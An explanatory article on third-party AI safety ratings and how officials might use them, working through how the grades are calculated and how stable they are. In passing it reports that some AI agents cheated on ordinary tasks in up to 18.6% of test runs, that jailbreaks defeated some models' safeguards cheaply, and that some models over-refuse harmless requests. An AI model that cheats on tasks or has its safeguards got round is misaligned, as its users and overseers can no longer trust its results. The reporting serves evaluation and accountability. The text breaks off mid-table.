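# How Regulators, Government Buyers and Courts Use AI Safety Ratings

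## What AI safety ratings are and what it means to use one

An AI safety rating, also called a scorecard, is a published grade that compares several AI developers or models on safety and comes from someone other than the developers. Nonprofits, university groups and private companies produce the ratings described here. No government runs any of these ratings, so a grade's official weight depends on how legislators, regulators, government buyers and judges choose to use it.

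The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example. The institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition, published in July. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C each, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The US company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

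The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. They sorted the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then divided the grading among themselves. The best grade in any domain was a B+, for Anthropic's information sharing. In existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems, no company got above a D+.

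The Summer 2026 edition appears to be the current one, as it was still the newest edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page on 2 December 2026. The institute released the previous edition on 2 December 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

### Rating companies and rating models

The AI Safety Index is mostly a practice rating, which is a rating of what a company does, promises or discloses about safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management, publishes a narrower one that covers only safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management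 in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Because the scores rate only the documents, a company would get the same score whether or not it kept its promises, and the paper lists this gap between commitments and practice among the limits of its method. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is also a practice rating, and it measures how much developers publish about their models.

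A model rating measures how a company's models behave in tests and does not assess the company's policies. Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, launched one called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, an attack meant to get round a model's safeguards, gets the model to help with chemical weapons. The chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

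Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its own Safety Index on the same day. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines five evaluations into one score and covers 56 models. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures safeguards by how much it costs to defeat them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards on two of the four models it tested withstood its attacks, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for under $300.

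Two other raters write for different readers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a benchmark called AILuminate to grade chat systems on their answers to hazardous prompts. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit best known for reviewing films and games for parents, assesses the risks that AI products pose to children and teenagers.

The two kinds of rating overlap. Four of the indicators in the AI Safety Index's current-harms domain are scores on safety benchmarks, so part of that practice rating is a model rating. For the index's safety-frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own panel did the grading. Both raters put Anthropic first, but an official comparing them is therefore not seeing two fully independent opinions.

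### Audits and certificates

Raters mostly work from outside the companies they rate. Those that rate company practices read what companies publish or volunteer, and Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' online interfaces. An audit, by contrast, is an examination against a stated standard by an independent party with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors access to the insides of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. An audit produces conclusions about one company, usually without ranking it against others.

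Audits vary a great deal in how much they can establish, so a developer's statement that it has been audited is of little use to readers unless they know what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

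A certificate is a short statement that an organisation or product met a named standard on a given date. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A certification body examines the company's internal procedures and then issues or refuses the certificate. A buyer learns from the certificate that the company has a system for managing AI risks, but not how often jailbreaks succeed against the company's model or whether a competitor's model resists them better.

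Payment separates the categories less clearly than access does. Companies normally pay for their own certificates, and often for their own audits, which gives the assessor a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. A rater that doesn't charge for its grades can still have commercial ties to the companies it grades. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) announced $40 million of venture funding and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's security platform. Gray Swan now rates customers' models, including OpenAI's. The company publishes an independence policy, but a procurement officer would still want to know about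 these ties.

The ratings in use in early December 2026 are these:

| Rating | Rater | Object rated | Type of evidence | Latest edition | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Public documents, company survey, benchmark scores | Summer 2026 (July) | Nonprofit that takes donations; the index names no donors |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI | Companies' safety frameworks | Text of the published frameworks | Update of July 2026 | Nonprofit |
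| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Developers' disclosures about their models | Public documents and information from developers | December 2025 | University research centre |
| AI risk assessments | Common Sense Media | AI products that children and teenagers may use | Product tests and review of policies | No fixed editions; product by product | Nonprofit; donors, foundations and business partners |
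| AILuminate | MLCommons | Chat systems' answers to hazardous prompts | Standard test prompts, some of them private | Version 1.0 (December 2024), with later additions | Consortium with member companies |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan | Behaviour of models and agents | Private benchmarks and public attack competitions | Launched 1 December 2026; continuous updates | Venture capital and sales, including to developers it rates |
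| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | Models' refusal of harmful and harmless requests | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Launched 1 December 2026 | Private company; NVIDIA and Microsoft are partners in its risk taxonomy |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | Safeguards of four models | Jailbreak attacks under identical conditions | July 2026 | Nonprofit that takes donations |

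The funding column is less informative than the others because raters seldom name their funders in the rating itself. Artificial Analysis calls NVIDIA and Microsoft "partners", a word that doesn't make clear whether either company contributed money. Both companies also build AI models. The table omits AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org, two projects by Zach Stein-Perlman, because he last updated them in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

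### Five levels of use

An official can use a rating by citing it in a footnote or by writing it into a statute. The level of use is how much an official decision depends on the rating. The examples below, including the Ashby Scorecard and Company X, are invented.

| Level of use | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | An official document names the rating, but the decision does not rest on it | A parliamentary committee notes in a background chapter that Company X got a D on the Ashby Scorecard, then recommends a law on other grounds |
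| Relied on as evidence | An official gives the rating as one reason for a decision | A health ministry rejects Company X's chatbot for hospital wards and cites the D alongside its own tests |
| Reason to open an inquiry | The rating prompts an investigation, which then produces its own findings | A regulator sees Company X fall from a C to an F and demands its incident records |
| Condition of purchase or approval | A supplier without a given grade is not eligible | A city's tender for translation software admits only suppliers with a B- or better |
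| Given effect by law | A statute or regulation attaches a legal consequence to the grade | A statute exempts developers with an A from yearly inspections |

The levels can be told apart by imagining the same decision without the rating. The committee's recommendation would stand. The ministry might still have rejected the chatbot, though with a weaker case. The regulator might never have written to Company X. In the last two examples, there would be no rule to apply. Officials applying those rules don't weigh the grade, so a supplier with a C+ is excluded from the tender however good its product is. The levels are only roughly ordered by how much a decision depends on the rating, because a rating may be the whole reason for an inquiry but have no effect on its result, while a grade that an official cites among other evidence may decide a close case.

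A law can cover the same ground as a rating without using the rating. The Future of Life Institute gave its graders a comparison of its domains with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with state laws in California, New York and Illinois. In this case, the rating drew on the code and these laws. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. That requirement gives legal effect to the frameworks, but not to SaferAI's scores for them.

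### Why press coverage is not official use

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the summer grades and presented the index as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative. An article like this is evidence that journalists found the index newsworthy, but a regulator may have read it and done nothing afterwards.

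News reports are also a poor substitute for the rating itself. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. The index ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth, and the article contradicts its own ranking elsewhere by placing DeepSeek just behind xAI, which came seventh. Whitehead (2026) called Gray Swan's tracker independent in the headline *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, but an official could not simply repeat that description because of who the company's customers are.

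A rater's hopes for its rating also do not count as use. In its two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute states that it wants to put reputational pressure on companies and help policymakers tell real safety measures from empty commitments. To find out whether policymakers used the index, we need to look for statutes, regulators' orders, tender documents, hearing transcripts and judgments that name it and show what part it played. A lawyer's brief that cites a grade shows that one side found it useful, but the court has relied on the grade only if the judge does so in the ruling.

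### What regulators, buyers and judges need

Regulators have to base their actions on a legal duty, and no company has a legal duty to earn a particular grade, so the detail beneath the grade is more useful to them. For each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues give a score, quotations from the company's framework and their reasoning, and a regulator can check the quoted passages against the statute. Regulators may also have powers that raters lack. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little. An agency that can demand internal documents could find out which is the case, so a low grade would mainly help it decide where to look.

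A government buyer wants to know whether a particular version of a product is safe enough for a particular job. A grade for the whole company can hide large differences between its products. In Gray Swan's test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Even a rating of a single model may not match what the buyer will install. For example, Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) without the safety filters that a buyer might add. A contract can also last for years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an assessment misleading within days or weeks.

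A court usually has to decide what one company did or knew at a particular time, and whether that caused the harm. Evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered up to June 2026 may have little bearing on a model from 2024. The institute also says it cannot independently verify companies' claims. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, which would make it hard for the opposing lawyer to question whoever gave a low grade. Test results for the exact model version in dispute would be easier to use if someone who ran the tests could explain them to the court.

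## How a company's grade is calculated

An official who relies on a grade may later have to explain it to a rejected supplier, a legislature or a judge. Some grades are easier to explain than others, because raters differ in how much they rely on expert judgement rather than arithmetic. The AI Safety Index relies a good deal on judgement, and its Summer 2026 edition shows how evidence about a company becomes a letter grade.

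### Choosing the companies and gathering the evidence

The Future of Life Institute wanted to grade the developers of the most capable models. To choose them, it consulted the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and considered whether each company was still investing in new frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research.

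A company outside the nine has no grade. Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, for example, have published safety frameworks but have no grade. A ministry that required its suppliers to hold a certain grade would exclude all three, even though the institute's reviewers hadn't considered them.

The institute's staff then filled in a grading sheet for each of the six domains. Information sharing has ten indicators, current harms nine, risk assessment six, and the other three domains four each. Of the 37 indicators, 35 came from the previous edition. The two new ones, both in current harms, cover serious safety incidents and military use of a company's AI. To fill gaps in the public record, the institute sent out its survey on 20 April, asking about matters such as whistleblower protection and the financial ties between companies and their outside testers. Answering the survey is one of the indicators,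 so a company that ignores it may lose credit for not answering as well as for whatever it could have disclosed.

The sheets contain facts, and the reviewers do the scoring. One indicator in risk assessment covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release. Under biological and chemical risks, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of test or outside check, describes comparisons with experts with doctorates, and gives OpenAI's reasons for the risk level it assigned. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned", and all three companies got an F in risk assessment.

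### Turning letters into a score

The seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Each graded domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain. They didn't score the indicators separately, and the institute set no fixed weights for them, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive while another cared more about a company's own tests.

The institute converts letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade-point averages. A B+ is worth 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F nothing. It then averages twice:

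Domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades in the domain ÷ number of reviewers who graded it

Overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Each domain counts for one sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

Anthropic got a C+ in risk assessment, a B- in current harms, a B- in safety frameworks, a D+ in existential safety, a B in governance and accountability, and a B+ in information sharing. Anyone who converts these letters back into numbers gets

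(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. It differs from the figure calculated from the letter grades because the institute averages the exact domain scores, while each letter shows only the band into which a score falls. Suppose three reviewers had given Anthropic a B, a B- and a C+ for risk assessment. Their average would be 2.67. If the scorecard showed this as a C+, a reader working from the letter would enter 2.3, which is 0.37 too low.

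The institute calls its numbers grade boundaries, and the published results fit a rule that always rounds down to the nearest boundary. If the institute rounded to the closest letter, six of the nine companies would have a better grade:

| Company | Published score | Average of its six domain letters | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the closest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | C+ | B- |
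| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | F | F |

The third column also supports this, because rounding to the closest letter would raise some averages and lower others, but all nine are lower than the published scores. Averaging the letters even reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher, but its letter average is 0.11 lower. Officials comparing companies should therefore start from the published scores rather than try to rebuild them from the letters.

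### OpenAI's missing 0.02

Under this rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, because a C+ starts at 2.30. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, with an arrow marking a fall from C+, but the results chapter of the same report describes 2.28 as a C+. Two officials could therefore quote different grades from the same report.

OpenAI had a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The summer scorecard shows that result only as a letter, but if the institute rounded down then too, OpenAI's winter score was between 2.30 and 2.69, and it fell by between 0.02 and 0.41 to reach 2.28. The summer edition also had nine indicators for current harms instead of the winter edition's seven, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined the panel. Either change could move a score by a few hundredths without any change in OpenAI's conduct.

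A government department that bought AI services only from companies graded C+ or better could have invited bids from both Anthropic and OpenAI in January 2026. From July it could have invited only Anthropic, and would have had no competition on price. If the minimum were a C, three companies would qualify, though Google DeepMind would do so by only 0.01. No company would qualify if the minimum were a B-, as Anthropic is 0.04 short.

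A single reviewer's grade can move a company across one of these boundaries. Even in a domain that all seven reviewers graded, changing one reviewer's grade for OpenAI from a C to a B would add 1/42, or about 0.024, to its overall score and restore its C+. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are within 0.05 of a boundary. An F covers every score from 0 to 0.69, while the bands from D- to B+ are only 0.3 or 0.4 wide, so xAI got the same F as Mistral despite scoring almost twice as much.

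Any pass mark can leave some companies just below it, but a letter grade also hides how close they came. A department that based its rule on the numerical score would at least see that OpenAI was 0.02 short, and could ask companies close to the pass mark for more evidence instead of rejecting them outright.

### Weighted criteria instead of expert discretion

Stelling and colleagues, whose study for SaferAI covers only safety frameworks, fixed their weights before scoring. A company's total is a weighted average of its scores on the 65 criteria:

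Total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight 65 × score 65)

Each criterion gets one of seven scores. A company's framework scores 0% if it never mentions the matter, 25% if it addresses it partially, 50% if moderately, and 100% if it could hardly be improved. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the grade: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, for a total of 34%.

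OpenAI came second with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so officials should treat G42's third place with some caution.

Because the weights are public, anyone can trace a total back to its parts. Within risk identification, coverage of known risks counts for 40%, the search for unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling (working out how a risk could lead to actual harm) for another 40%. Before rounding, Anthropic's scores on these were 37.5%, 0% and 28.5%, so its result for the heading is

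(0.4 × 37.5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 28.5) = 26.4%

Readers can also calculate how much an improvement would raise a company's total. One criterion is whether a company explains why it leaves certain risks out of its framework. This makes up half of the score for known risks, which is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%, of the total. Anthropic scored 25% on it and OpenAI 50%, so matching OpenAI would raise Anthropic's total by 1.25 points. Nobody outside the panel can do this calculation for the AI Safety Index, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

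Scoring still requires judgement, even though the weights are fixed. One researcher scored the criteria under the first three headings, another scored risk governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" or "moderately". On the criterion about excluded risks, that disagreement would make a difference of 1.25 points, which is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the disagreement is visible, a regulator who thinks a score is too harsh can read the quoted passage, change the score and recalculate the total.

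Expert discretion lets reviewers respond to facts that a checklist would miss. The AI Safety Index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of the company. Meta would have received credit for the policy under a method that scores only documents. Discretion can also lead reviewers to disagree. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers saw little to evaluate on whistleblowing, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. This matters little to an official who needs a broad, informed opinion, but one who has to defend excluding a particular supplier would have trouble showing which facts produced the grade.

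### Counting yes-or-no indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index goes further in reducing judgement at the scoring stage. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which a company either satisfies or doesn't. The formula is a count:

Score = number of indicators satisfied, out of 100

This method is the easiest of the four to check. If a company disputes its score on an indicator, the question is whether it disclosed a particular fact, and exactly one point is at stake. But every indicator is worth the same, however important it is, and a company that discloses almost everything an indicator requires gets zero for it, just like one that discloses nothing. Two companies with 40 points each may also have disclosed different things.

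This method requires judgement mainly in writing the indicators and deciding how much disclosure is enough for a yes. For the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford University (2025) pointed out that this was the first edition to change the original indicators, so the drop alone doesn't show that companies became more secretive. The average also covers a different set of companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which were scored for the first time.

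Suppose a regulation had offered lighter reporting duties to any developer with at least 50 points. In December 2025 that threshold would have become harder to reach without any legislator voting for a stricter rule. An official can avoid this by naming a particular edition of the index in the rule, but the rule then becomes outdated as the technology changes. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their criteria fixed so that scores remain comparable over time. The Future of Life Institute keeps most indicators from one edition to the next and adds a few.

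### Absolute standards and ranks

The AI Safety Index's grading sheets required reviewers to measure each company against an absolute standard, not against its competitors, so every company could fail or every company could get an A. This makes a grade more useful to an official than a rank. A rule that admitted the three highest-ranked companies would admit them however poor their practices, while a rule that required a B would currently admit none.

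A company's rank also depends on how its competitors do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, but its grade improved only from D to D+, and part of its climb came from xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh. Ranks also don't show how far apart companies are. Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud hold consecutive places, but Meta leads Z.ai by 0.44 points and Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. A rank still helps a buyer who must choose one of the companies and wants the best available, but it is of little help to a regulator who has to decide whether the best is good enough.

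A grade against an absolute standard depends on how high the rater sets the standard. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, a failing mark in most schools. The grades differed even though the institute had borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this domain. They apply to different versions of the framework, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had scored. The change is unlikely to explain the gap, as the institute's reviewers criticised the new version for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause development.

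More likely, the raters had different ideas of what a good score means. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, and they think low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. To show what is already feasible, they also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion would score 54%. A regulator could cite this figure when a company calls a requirement impractical, since at least one competitor has already put each of these practices in writing.

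An official cannot tell from these scores whether a company complies with the law. The European and American provisions that the Future of Life Institute showed its reviewers did not set grading thresholds, so a company with a C may be fully complying with the law or breaking it.

### One grade or a profile

An overall grade lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Anthropic's B+ in information sharing and D+ in existential safety average to 2.3, the value of a C+. An official who considers preparation for extreme risks essential would do better to set a minimum grade for that domain. But even a minimum of C in every domain would exclude every company, because the best grade in existential safety is a D+.

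Companies can also rank differently in a single domain than they do overall. Meta has a better overall grade than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but it got a D- in current harms, where they each got a C-. A school authority that cared mostly about how a chatbot behaves today might prefer to compare companies by their grades in that domain. To use domain grades this way, the authority has to decide which domains matter and give reasons for its choice. Each supplier will probably recommend the domain in which it did best.

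The same problem arises inside a model rating. For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis calculates two rates: the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and the share of harmless requests that it answers. It combines them in what it calls a "refusal-weighted mean". In its simplest form, such a mean is

Score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

where w is the weight on refusals and is greater than one half. With a w of 0.7, a model that refused every request would score 70, and a model that refused nothing and answered every harmless question would score 30. Artificial Analysis favours refusals because of the kind of harms it tests.

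The choice of w can determine which of two models is rated safer. One of the index's five evaluations is adapted from *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety that pairs each dangerous request with a harmless counterpart. *FORTRESS* reports risk and over-refusal separately. Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, so it was fairly safe but often refused harmless requests. OpenAI's o1 had a higher risk score, 21.69, but an over-refusal score of only 5.2.

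We can illustrate this roughly by subtracting both scores from 100 and treating the results as refusal and compliance rates. With equal weights, o1 leads Claude 86.6 to 82.1. With a w of 0.8, Claude leads 84.4 to 81.6. The two models tie at a w of about 0.69, so a fairly small disagreement about the importance of refusals would reverse the ranking.

A single score is convenient for an official comparing dozens of models, but how much each kind of error matters depends on how the model will be used. A tax office that runs a public helpline will receive many harmless questions and few requests for help with weapons, so it would probably accept a somewhat lower refusal rate on dangerous requests if the model also rejected fewer harmless ones. A laboratory that gives its staff a model with detailed knowledge of pathogens would make the opposite choice. Both should ask for the two rates separately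 before they look at the combined score.

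## Whether the grades measure safety

A correctly calculated grade can still be a poor guide to how safe a company is. An official deciding whether to trust a rating can check its reliability (whether different graders, or the same method repeated, give the same result), its agreement with other ratings, and its predictive validity (whether better grades are followed by fewer or smaller harms). A rating can pass the first two checks and fail the third. For example, seven reviewers and other raters could all agree that a company has excellent policies, but the company might still have more accidents than its competitors.

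### Agreement between graders

Suppose four reviewers grade a company's risk assessment. The average is 2.0, a C, whether all four give it a C or two give it a B+ and two give it a D-. The unanimous C would probably stay the same with different reviewers, but the split panel's grade would rise to a C+ if one of the harsh reviewers left. An official who sees only the C can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

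Statisticians measure agreement between graders by comparing two sources of variation:

Reliability = variance between companies ÷ (variance between companies + variance between reviewers grading the same company)

The result is 1 if reviewers always agree, and close to 0 if a company's grade depends mostly on who gave it. The nine overall scores in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index have a variance of about 0.7, a rough measure of how far apart the companies are. But the Future of Life Institute publishes only averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can calculate the variance between reviewers.

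Suppose, for illustration, that four reviewers graded each domain and their grades for the same company typically differed from the average by half a point. The error in a domain score would be about 0.5 ÷ √4, or 0.25. Averaging six domains would reduce it to 0.25 ÷ √6, or about 0.10, and the error in the gap between two companies would be about 0.14. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would then be fairly reliable, OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would be borderline, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud would be meaningless. If grades typically differed from the average by a whole point, even Anthropic's lead would be in doubt.

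The institute acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights can make their grading less consistent. Confidentiality may help reviewers criticise powerful companies freely, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

SaferAI's study of safety frameworks doesn't show whether two researchers working separately would have given the same scores, because Stelling and colleagues reviewed each other's scores and revised them until little disagreement remained. The study includes more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, so an outside group, such as a university team, could test this. The group could read the same passages from the companies' frameworks with the scores hidden, score the 780 combinations of company and criterion again, and compare the results.

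The reliability of a model rating depends mostly on whether a repeated test would give the same score. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, from errors by the models that judge the answers, and from chat systems that answer the same prompt differently each time. The choice of prompts alone can change a score by more than the gap between two good models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes a test of 400 harmful requests. If a model refuses 95% of them, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is therefore about two points either way, so a model that refuses 96% may be no safer.

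The lab also marks this test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. The responses come from HELM Safety, one of the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index's current-harms domain. HELM Safety gives the model each harmful request directly, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different model to judge the replies. One model could therefore get two very different HarmBench scores even if both tests were run correctly.

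### Changing the weights

Outsiders can't check whether the AI Safety Index's reviewers agree, but they can check how much the ranking depends on giving all six domains equal weight. The calculation starts from the published letters, converted into numbers:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
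| Safety frameworks | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Existential safety | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Information sharing | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

No number in OpenAI's column is higher than Anthropic's, and none in Google DeepMind's is higher than OpenAI's. If w₁ to w₆ are the weights on the six domains in the order above, the leads are

Anthropic over OpenAI = 0.7w₂ + 0.4w₃ + 1.0w₅ + 0.6w₆

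OpenAI over Google DeepMind = 0.3w₃ + 0.3w₄ + 0.3w₅

Because weights can't be negative, changing them can erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind, but can't reverse either one. Anthropic and OpenAI tie if only risk assessment and existential safety count, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie if only risk assessment, current harms and information sharing count.

This is true of the letters but not quite of the exact scores behind them. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, although both companies got a C+ there. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 amounts to 2.28 points across the six domains, and two companies with the same C+ can't be more than 0.4 apart. Even if OpenAI led risk assessment by the full 0.4, that domain would have to count for about 57% of the total for OpenAI to catch up, with the other five sharing the rest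 equally. An official who gives risk assessment any ordinary weight can be confident that Anthropic would stay ahead.

The lower places are less stable. Removing current harms moves xAI from seventh to fifth:

| Company | Current harms | Sum of the other five domains | Average of all six | Average without current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.7 | 12.6 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.0 | 10.6 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
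| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 9.7 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 0.7 | 5.6 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Z.ai | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

xAI averages (0.7 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.54, Alibaba Cloud (0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.48, and Z.ai (0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) ÷ 5 = 0.34. Z.ai earned half of its total across the six domains in current harms, where xAI failed.

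The letter grades may exaggerate this change too. xAI's published score of 0.65 means its six domain scores total about 3.9, and its F in current harms could be any score from 0 to 0.69. Without that domain, xAI would average between 0.64 and 0.78, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.65 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. If the companies were ranked on these averages using exact scores, xAI could be anywhere from fifth to seventh.

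If the current harms domain counted for more than about 39% of the total, with the remaining weight split equally among the other domains, Alibaba Cloud would pass Meta based on the letter grades. A ministry that wants to rule out the weakest companies should therefore not rely on the exact rankings below third place. It can be much more confident that all of these companies score well below Google DeepMind.

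### Agreement between ratings

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study both cover five companies. The percentages below come from Stelling and colleagues' study. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these percentages are for older frameworks than the ones the index's reviewers saw.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, overall | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
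| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| SaferAI's study, total | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| AI Safety Index, governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| SaferAI's study, risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

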